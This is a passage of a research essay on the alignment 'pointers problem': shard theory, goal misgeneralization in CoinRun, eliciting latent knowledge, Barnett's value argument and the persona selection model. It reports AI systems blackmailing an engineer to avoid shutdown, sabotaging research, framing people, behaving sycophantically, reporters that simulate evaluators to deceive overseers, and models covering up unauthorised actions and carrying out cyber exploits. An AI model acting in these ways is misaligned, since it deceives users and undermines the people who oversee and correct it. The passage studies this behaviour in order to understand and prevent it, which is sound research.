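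The tasks then get harder, and include winning simulated chess games and solving mazes. Each ends near a diamond, with a reward. The engineers also offer the robot gambles, such as a 50% chance of five diamonds instead of two for certain. They reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalise it for making the safe choice. This pushes the robot towards caring about the expected number of diamonds, at least in similar situations.

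The robot never needs an exact definition of diamond. The more strongly something activates its diamond concept, the more strongly the robot pursues it, so it prefers typical diamonds to doubtful ones. Its concept came from examples rather than a list of atoms, so it could presumably learn about protons and neutrons without trouble, which is an advantage over AIXI-atomic.

Turner presents all this as a plausible story with many invented details, and thinks general AI is more likely to come from language modelling. The aim is also more modest than Arbital's, since the AI only has to make a great many diamonds, not as many as possible. (It may also kill everyone, which Turner accepts for the purposes of a story about diamonds.)

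### Soares's objections

Nate Soares replied in October 2022, objecting among other things that a robot trained only to approach diamonds never learns to think. He argued that tasks that do require thinking would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the chess games and mazes already require thinking, and agreed that other shards would form.

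Soares also expects the robot to become attached to proxies, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why these attachments would replace an attachment to diamonds rather than accompany it. But he conceded that the right shard may be hard to form, and called this a main way the plan could fail. The maze network gives each of them some support, because it sought both the corner and the cheese.

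Even if a diamond shard forms, Soares thinks reflection could reshape it unpredictably. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. Someone who notices this might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of her, or decide that she cares too much about the ones she can see. People also don't always act on the stronger feeling. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may end up heeding the unease.

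Turner argues that an agent motivated mainly by diamonds will judge any proposed change to its values by whether it leads to more diamonds, and will reject a utility function that leads to fewer. Unendorsed shards, such as the enjoyment of mockery, are vulnerable because they directly oppose other strong shards. A shard for making staples, by contrast, would compete with the diamond shard only for materials, which the two could divide.

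This is a good argument if, as Turner assumes, the diamond shard is strong when the agent starts to reflect. It also holds only if the agent's concept of diamond stays the same. If further learning has widened the concept to include perfect simulations of diamonds, the agent will use the wider concept to judge whether a plan leads to diamonds, and will find nothing wrong with filling its computers with simulated ones.

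Readers of the exchange argued over whether human beings are a counterexample to Soares. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and gave them desires for things like sex and the safety of their children. One commenter pointed out that people have not stopped having children as they have become more capable. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The first answered that some people still choose to have large families. The example suggests that a proxy can, to a large extent, stop serving its original purpose without failing completely. This also happened without an ontological crisis, since contraception changed people's options but not their concepts.

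### When an agent makes its values consistent

Turner expects the shards in his robot to reach an agreement, which he calls a values handshake, and so produce a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". Suppose the robot passes up a brief chance to obtain a hundred distant diamonds because a nearby one has activated its desire to look at diamonds. It could have collected the distant ones first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. The shard for obtaining diamonds and the shard for looking at them would both do better under a policy that avoided such mistakes, so an agent able to modify itself has a reason to adopt one.

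But an agent with a utility function over the variables in its world model can have an ontological crisis in the original sense. So on Turner's own account, shards postpone the crisis. They might postpone it long enough, because by then the agent could read its own weights, keep backups and test changes on a copy of itself. These abilities would help an agent preserve its goal, but they don't determine what the goal refers to when several things in the new model correspond equally well to its old referent.

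Some shard theorists may not expect this outcome. An interview with Pope on AXRP (2023) discusses whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless, coherent optimiser or more like a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". If the AI stays a mishmash, it has no utility function that could become undefined, but it keeps making mistakes like the one with the hundred diamonds.

Defenders of the handshake stress that an agent's existing shards determine which utility function it adopts. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would not knowingly adopt a utility function whose best outcome was a universe full of tiny dog-like and diamond-like patterns, because its dog shard would steer it away. Critics worry that the choice could be a mistake, or could suit the AI and not us. Competition might also force an agent to become more systematic before it is ready. The dog shard protects only against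 consequences the agent can foresee, and the agent's foresight is likely to be worst in an unfamiliar ontology.

The shards may not have equal influence on the result. One commenter expects the few closest to the agent's reflective thinking, perhaps those for curiosity or gaining power, to determine most of it. For example, the commenter's own urge to eat ice cream on seeing it is not a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable, and might not survive reflection. Another commenter suggests treating reflection as one more training context and rewarding the agent when it reflects and concludes in favour of diamonds. That could work, but it is still an open question how far a desire learned in mazes would carry over to reflection.

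Reflection can change the agent's ontology as well as its values. Turner lists this among the unsolved parts of the proposal. An AI might first think of itself as a robot with a body, and then realise that it is running on many computers in a server farm. If one of its shards values being near diamonds, that shard might then respond to diamonds near the robot's body, to diamonds near the computers, or to neither. This is very close to an ontological crisis, and it doesn't require a utility function.

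### Losing one's faith

People are the only examples of learned minds that have been through such changes. *Ontological crisis*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's reference pages, applies the term to humans as well as machines. Its clearest human example is a believer who loses faith in God. Motivations that came from a religious view of life may suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless. The entry describes a deep crisis, after which the person rebuilds their preferences to fit their new view of the world.

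Nobody gave the believer a utility function over religious variables, so a mind evidently doesn't need one to have a crisis of this kind. But shard theory can explain part of what happens to her. She probably still gets hungry, loves her children and dislikes being lied to, because those responses never depended on theology. She loses her account of how they fitted together and which should come first. If she used to decide questions like whether to care for her parents or take a job abroad by asking what God wanted, her remaining desires may not be enough to decide them.

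The crisis therefore seems to affect people most where they have made their values systematic. Someone who went to church out of habit and never reasoned from doctrine might stop believing with little disturbance. This is a conjecture, because the entry gives an example, not a study, but it fits the prediction that an agent becomes vulnerable as it turns its shards into general principles.

The believer also knows that something is wrong, so she can put off large decisions, talk to friends, and think about which of her old commitments she still wants. The robot that always moves three times can do none of this. Noticing a crisis may be painful for a person, but an AI that noticed one and stopped to ask for help would be much safer than one that didn't.

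### When further training moves a concept

An agent that never reflects can still lose the connection between its concepts and its behaviour if engineers continue to train it. Suppose the hospital robot's network has one number for infection and another for dehydration, each 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. A learned tendency gives antibiotics whenever the first number is above 0.5. The engineers then train the network to predict more accurately, and it happens to reorganise the two numbers:

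$$\text{first} = 0.6\,I + 0.8\,D \qquad \text{second} = 0.8\,I - 0.6\,D$$

Here $I$ is infection and $D$ is dehydration. No information has been lost, because 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second still gives $I$ exactly. The parts of the network that make predictions can adjust to the new arrangement during training. If the tendency to give antibiotics stays as it was, it now responds to a value of 0.6 for a patient who is only infected and 0.8 for one who is only dehydrated, so the robot gives antibiotics to both. Checking only the infected patients would not reveal this change.

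In this made-up case, the robot has no utility function and its world model is as good as ever, yet its behaviour now refers to something else. De Blanc's agent would at least have had no utility defined for the new states, whereas the robot has an incorrect number for every patient.

Turner's proposal guards against this by continuing to reward the robot while it learns to predict, so training can adjust the attachment as the concept changes. If the hospital robot lost 0.1 reward for every unnecessary antibiotic, the penalties for giving them to dehydrated patients would soon correct the tendency. Turner also expects rewards to protect the diamond concept because decisions based on it keep succeeding, which would leave a more alien concept little chance to replace it.

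That expectation depends on early learning having a lasting effect, and a commenter on the proposal doubts that it always will. When a network gets something right, training tends to strengthen every part that contributed, not only the shard that was there first. The commenter also suspects that early learning matters less in very large networks, where each update makes a smaller change, although more data might offset this. Turner cites a study that found that different networks learn to classify the examples in a dataset in a similar order. This makes it more plausible that engineers could predict which concepts a network learns first, but it doesn't show that those concepts will persist.

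What the network is trained to do also affects which distinctions it makes. Vakalis (2026) argues in *The Rank-One Corner* that a task requires only a few predictive quantities from a world model, and that how many of these the model learns to represent depends on the dimensionality of its training objective, not on its capacity or observations. The result is about what a model learns initially, but if something similar holds when training continues, engineers who switched a robot to a narrower objective could not count on it to keep a concept that the new objective didn't require, even if it saw the same patients.

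Continued rewards can also preserve a connection between a behaviour and the wrong concept. A robot that earns its reward in corridors of four cells can keep earning it by moving right three times. Rewards keep a behaviour connected to the intended concept only in the situations where they are given, and only as well as they distinguish that concept from everything that accompanies it.

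## Can training on feedback point a system at the wrong thing?

The standard example of training that fits two targets equally well is a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. An agent that tries to get the coin therefore earns the same reward in every level as one that tries to reach the right-hand end.

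### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with a coin at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct in every training level, so a badly written reward didn't cause the failure.

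Counting coins alone would have hidden this, because an agent can look partly successful by picking up coins it happens to pass. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent used to estimate how often such chance pickups occur got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this small difference.

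Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agent had learned instead. Besides its policy, it had a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when the coin was absent. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, away from the place its critic valued most. Instead of learning about the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, so an engineer who looked for the agent's goal in its critic would find the wrong one.

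In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear whether that was the wrong goal, because the designers could have meant "yellow things" or "lines", and the training fit both.

Langosco and colleagues define a policy as having a "goal" if its path is better explained by a range of goal-seeking agents than by a range of fixed rules linking observations to moves. This definition only requires the policy to act as if it has a goal, so these experiments do not show that the network stores one.

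### How many exceptions are enough?

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins wherever the coins were placed.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1 in each of those levels, or at most 0.01 on average across all levels. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at this one.

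To fix this, they propose having a second program choose the training levels, looking for those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores the coin, this program would choose only levels with the coin somewhere else. The average loss would then be close to 1, so training could not stop there. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible against an ideal program of this kind cannot have the wrong goal in any of the levels the program could choose.

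The researchers tested both methods in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The best version of the new method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it required the highest possible score for each level as an input. In the most complex game, a version that had to estimate that score did worse than ordinary training.

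The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels. That is easy in a game, where the program can check whether the agent has touched the coin. But when people want a system to track something they can't observe, they may not know the right answer in exactly the cases that would distinguish the two targets.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, poses this problem using a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

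Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage that follows. So the engineers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

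Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places contains them. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. In the training situations, people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. If a robber later fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

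Better training data would rule out some simulators but not all. Suppose the camera has a hundred security flaws that a person could think of, and an operator secretly exploits one of them and then labels the footage correctly. A simulator that copies an ordinary viewer will get this example wrong, but one that checks all hundred flaws, as a very thorough person would, will get it right. The thorough simulator will still fail if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

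### Ontology identification by training

The direct translator does the same job as de Blanc's $\phi$, which mapped the states of a new model to those of an old one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case in which the AI's model is a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. Engineers supply labelled answers and use training to search for the correspondence, whereas in the older problem someone writes down a goal and looks for its place in the model.

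They expected the mismatch to be less tidy than a change from classical to quantum physics. They worried most about messy models whose contents people might not recognise as concepts at all. They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty this accounted for, and said it might be 50% or 5%.

One objection is that no automatic method could find the translation without information about human values. Suppose a method uses a limited set of labelled cases to produce a reporter that never outputs a wrong "yes" and outputs a correct "yes" in at least one new case. Engineers could add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. If they could always find a suitable predictor for the next round, they could repeat this until the reporter answered every case correctly, however strange.

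Some of those cases depend on what people care about. If an operation turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. To answer correctly that the dog is no longer healthy but the diamond is still safe, a reporter needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. The labelled cases contained only factual answers, so it is hard to see where that information would come from.

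A natural reply is that the reporter doesn't have to answer every case. It could output "unclear" for the dog, and the AI could keep to plans whose results are clear. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions for this reason. Those who raise the objection answer that using "unclear" correctly also takes knowledge of human values, since the reporter has to distinguish mirroring a dog, which matters, from turning it round, which doesn't.

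The objection does not prove that automation is impossible, because the repetition may stop early if no suitable predictor is found. But it is right that people's purposes partly determine which cases are clear. Suppose the robot fits the patient with a motorised brace that lets her climb the stairs. Whether she has got her strength back depends on why she wanted it, and the robot could not learn that from a thousand correct labels for patients without braces.

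### Why a model of the evaluator always scores well

In a discussion of his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that engineers who judge a system only by its outputs cannot distinguish one that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model whatever produces the feedback. This argument applies to the reporter and to most other kinds of training. In shard theory's terms, training may or may not weaken the other shards, but it does not select against a shard that predicts the feedback well.

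Suppose engineers train the hospital robot to report infections, using doctors' judgements as the right answers. The doctors are always right, except that they miss infections in patients who take a fever-suppressing drug. If the training data include 20 such infections, a robot that reports infections will have 20 answers marked wrong, while a robot that predicts the doctors' judgements will have none. If the engineers remove those 20 cases, both robots will score perfectly, but they will still give different answers when an infected patient takes the drug.

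*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for each of these two situations. It calls an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under the training feedback simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

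The second theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It rules out certainty only for methods that have no preference among agents that perform equally well, and it doesn't show that a simulator is likely. But Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share all their variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so the ambiguity remains even without an ontology mismatch. A robot could have exactly the doctors' concept of infection and still report what the doctors would say.

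Part of the original pointers problem also applies to trained systems. In Wentworth's version, something has to determine what the patient's strength corresponds to in the robot's model. Training on feedback leaves the same question open. Her strength, her belief about it and a nurse's rating of it may agree in every training case, so the data do not determine which of them the robot's behaviour will track.

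A utility function that lacks its inputs has no counterpart in the CoinRun agent. Like the robot that always moved right three times, the agent had no undefined goal to stop it, so engineers can't find the problem by looking for an undefined term. They have to find a situation in which pursuing the different possible targets would lead to different behaviour, and know which behaviour would be right there.

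### Might training favour the intended concept?

In practice, training methods favor some ways of fitting the feedback over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If a language model already has a clear concept of a correct answer, "give correct answers" may be a simpler fit to the feedback than "give correct answers except where this evaluator is wrong". The paper also cites experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes.

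The same tendency can work against the designers when an evaluator's mistakes follow a simple pattern. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward. Harris and colleagues give it as an example of an error that training tends to keep.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a rule for each concept, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the translator may have to grow as the AI's model gets larger and less like ours, while the simulator stays the same size. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour the simulator. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true of a concept, that point may never come, because the AI's model would already contain something close to the concept. The penalty is therefore more reassuring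 for "diamond" than for "honesty".

Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues found this approach harder to dismiss. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so a translator can look up the answer, while a simulator has to work it out from the footage from scratch. The researchers left open whether some set of training questions could make this advantage large enough for the penalty to favor the translator.

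Harris and colleagues try to make the evaluator's faults explicit instead. In one experiment, a language model received a one-digit addition with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was correct. The prompt also stated how suggestible the evaluator was. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned the suggestibility score, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The researchers then set the stated suggestibility to zero, a value that never appeared in training. The model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

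The average combines six training runs in which the model learned to respond to the description with three in which it stayed sycophantic. The task was also fairly easy, because honesty already received more reward than agreement whenever the score was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern it had seen, rather than discover what an honest answer was. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on politically slanted writing labelled with its slant, then asked for unbiased writing. The labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the share had been 82.0% before any training on slanted writing.

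Both experiments depend on the model understanding "zero suggestibility" or "unbiased" as the researchers intended. Training on written principles likewise depends on the model understanding the words as intended. That is plausible for addition, where the model surely knows that 3 + 4 is not 8. It would be harder to rely on the model's understanding if the description were of an evaluator who knows everything about a patient's strength.

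### Looking inside

Demski's argument and the theorems of Friedl and colleagues apply only to methods that judge outputs. Demski suggests giving feedback on how a system thinks as well as on what it does, or building in strong prior assumptions that favour the right interpretation. Under his proposal, the system would treat all feedback as fallible evidence about what people value.

Giving feedback on a system's thinking requires some way to read that thinking. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on a language model's internal activity to detect whether a statement is true. It reports that the probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, and presents them as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

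But a probe trained on human labels is itself a small reporter. If people labelled every training statement correctly, "true" and "people would think it true" fit the labels equally well, and the probe may have learned either. Keeping the probe small helps, because a small probe can't simulate a person by itself. However, it could still read off a prediction of human opinion that the language model has already made, and a model trained on human writing is likely to make one. To tell which the probe has learned, researchers need to test it on statements that most people get wrong but that can be checked another way. For the hospital robot, these might be statements about infections that the doctors missed and a laboratory later confirmed.

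The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes another proposal, which compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while a translator does not. Engineers could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ, without knowing which world is which. But because they would reward any difference in the answers, a reporter could earn the reward by responding to something else that differs between the worlds, such as whether the thief's van was parked outside, and never mention the theft.

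The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* again aims to separate predictions that the diamond will actually stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. It proposes learning what normally happens inside the predictor when it expects to see the diamond, and raising an alarm when something else produces the same expectation. This could work without a full translation, because it requires detecting that the usual explanation no longer holds, rather than finding a variable for the diamond. The method would still need a way to tell which changes matter. A new lamp in the vault also changes why the camera shows a diamond, and if every harmless change like this raised an alarm, a guard would soon stop checking.

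## Does describing values in human language solve the pointers problem?

The vault's engineers needed a reporter because they couldn't read the predictor's variables. Language models seem to avoid much of this difficulty. They learn from text that people wrote and use words like "healthy" and "honest" much as people do, so a developer can ask one to be honest without defining honesty. Arbital's programmers, by contrast, had to define diamond in terms of atoms.

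### Asking a model what is good

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make people more optimistic about alignment. Barnett was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who often illustrated the problem with wishes that go wrong. Yudkowsky wrote of someone who wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron. Both requests leave out most of what the person cares about, and nobody could write all of it down.

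GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant. The institute's researchers had always expected a powerful AI to understand people, but such an AI might lie about what it knew or say nothing. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good, and he thought its answers were nearly as reliable as an average person's. He concluded that developers would soon have a "human value function" they could consult, even if they still didn't know how to make an AI care about maximising it.

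Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because engineers have to get a lot of information into the preferences instead of just one bit, which makes that unreliable step harder.

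Another commenter suggested Barnett could answer that if a language model already contains the information, the engineers' message can be as short as "ask the model what's good". For example, 20 bits are enough to pick out one concept from a million. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short message, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the context, whereas a built-in language model could share the AI's world model and follow its reasoning.

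The argument is right about the phone, but "what people would call good" is presumably also one of the million concepts, so it takes 20 bits too. A short message therefore doesn't prevent training from selecting a model of the evaluator. As one commenter pointed out, what matters is how complex a goal is given the world model, and whether the intended goal is simpler than the others that would do equally well in training.

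Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than a human's. That seems fair for a system that answers questions, but less so for one that searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, of which 10 are excellent, and the language model judging them recognises all 10 but also mistakes 1% of the others for excellent. It would approve about 110 plans, and about 100 of those would be mistakes, even though it judged 99% of all the plans correctly. A human judge with the same error rate would do no better.

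A language model can also assess only what is described to it. Before it could assess whether the hospital robot's patient had regained her strength, something would have to translate the robot's bacterial counts into words, which is again the problem of ontology identification. This step may be unnecessary if the language model is itself the robot's world model, at least while its concepts stay close to those in human writing.

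One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement that would settle this. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the real question was whether powerful models would care *robustly*. To do that, they would have to apply those preferences correctly in new cases, not also care about competing things, and keep doing so under much more optimisation.

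This is a better question because experiments can help answer it. The experiments described earlier are not very encouraging, since models with stable rankings of outcomes wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked highly. But Barnett establishes that nobody has to write human values out by hand, and that current language models are not much like the overly literal genie. A year later, Barnett restated the argument in roughly these terms and regretted the original wording. The reply to Barnett establishes that this argument leaves the question of motivation open, but not that the motivation is missing.

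### Pointing to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of how a word in a training document could affect what a model does. The paper comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. During pretraining, a network learns to predict how documents continue. In one of the paper's example stories, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. After enough documents, it can simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

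Developers then train the network on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the network's picture of who the Assistant is. The developers point to a character instead of writing a utility function over variables, and the character's values come with the rest of its personality. If the hospital robot's engineers pointed to a conscientious nurse, they would get many behaviors they had never thought to list, such as not waking a patient to ask if she is asleep.

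The theory explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give such a reply. If $M$ is a malicious character, $C$ a conscientious one and $y$ the reply, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid y)}{P(C \mid y)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(y \mid M)}{P(y \mid C)}$$

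Suppose the network starts out 95% sure that the Assistant is conscientious, and that a malicious programmer would insert the flaw half the time but a conscientious one only 1% of the time. After one example, the probability of malice rises from 5% to about 72%. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay at 5%. Researchers do find that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misbehaviour. (The numbers are made up, and Marks and colleagues think that treating all later training as an update of this kind goes somewhat too far.)

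Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside GPT-4o, in work cited by Marks and colleagues. One feature became more active after narrow training made the model misbehave broadly. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing it. This is good causal evidence that the model reuses a character it had already learned. The example may not be representative, because reused features are probably easier for researchers to recognise than features that later training creates from scratch.

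Pointing to a character can go wrong in much the same way as pointing to a variable. If developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential, they could reward it for saying that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. Either answer protects the instructions, but the first fits a character who is willing to lie. The model also learns characters from pretraining that developers don't want. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of an AI in stories about AI takeover. Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer.

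Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims itself. At the other, it is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and the network learns to switch personalities until it finds one that a given user can't stop talking to. None of these personalities needs to care about engagement. An engineer who checked each personality's values would find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole would be pursuing a goal nobody chose.

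In one of their experiments, the Assistant's preferences affected the model's predictions outside the Assistant's own lines. In a typical version, a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will work out a probability with dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* message, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the network it was trained from was close to even. A description of the Assistant's character would not obviously have led anyone to expect its preferences to affect predictions about a coin.

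### Training on reasons

If developers can point to a character by describing it, training on a good description should improve behaviour in situations the description never mentions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their main measure was how often a model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on several sets of written examples (a token is a word or part of a word):

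| Extra training examples | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

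The first set of examples showed the right action every time but barely helped. The researchers produced a better set by telling the model that wrote the examples to take its ethical obligations seriously, then deleting this instruction before training on the results. The new examples showed the same action but also gave reasons for it.

The result from the advice conversations is the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI, which has no tools and nothing at stake, helps the user think it through. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So most of the improvement came from what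 the answers said rather than the format of the conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. None of the stories was written to address blackmail, and many just described difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The persona selection model implies this result, because the stories change the network's predictions about what an AI character is like.

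Other findings suggest that the training documents taught the models a good deal about a character called Claude, but that the models did not always act as if they were that character. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think".

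In tests on a smaller model, the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. We can therefore infer little about whether a character would survive much longer training on programming and mathematics, where the reward depends only on the right answer. In separate work on automating alignment training, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

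Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), who had helped propose the persona selection model, gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

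This contradicts the earlier results less than it may seem to. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same weakness in the obvious method, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. They had also warned that their tests covered a limited set of scenarios. They showed that some descriptions of values carry over surprisingly far, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't count on this.

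A model could also give all the right reasons for an action but choose it for different ones, and this is getting harder to check. Kutasov and colleagues trained on the explanations the model gives to users, not on its private reasoning. Lindsey reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out any reasoning.

### Beyond anything in human text

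People who think current models have good values can still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after idealised reflection. evhub calls the choice between them "a pretty close call", but expects alignment to be a serious problem in the future.

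*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post from March 2026, gives one reason for such worries. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) The post accepts the persona selection model as roughly true and argues that it fails on its own terms.

The argument begins with why a helpful character is so easy to train. The post compares a pretrained network to a market whose traders bet on the next word. Traders who predicted human writing well got rich, and a few examples of helpful behaviour only move money between these traders. But none of them got rich by predicting a real superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever written anything, and people wrote the lines of the superintelligent characters in fiction.

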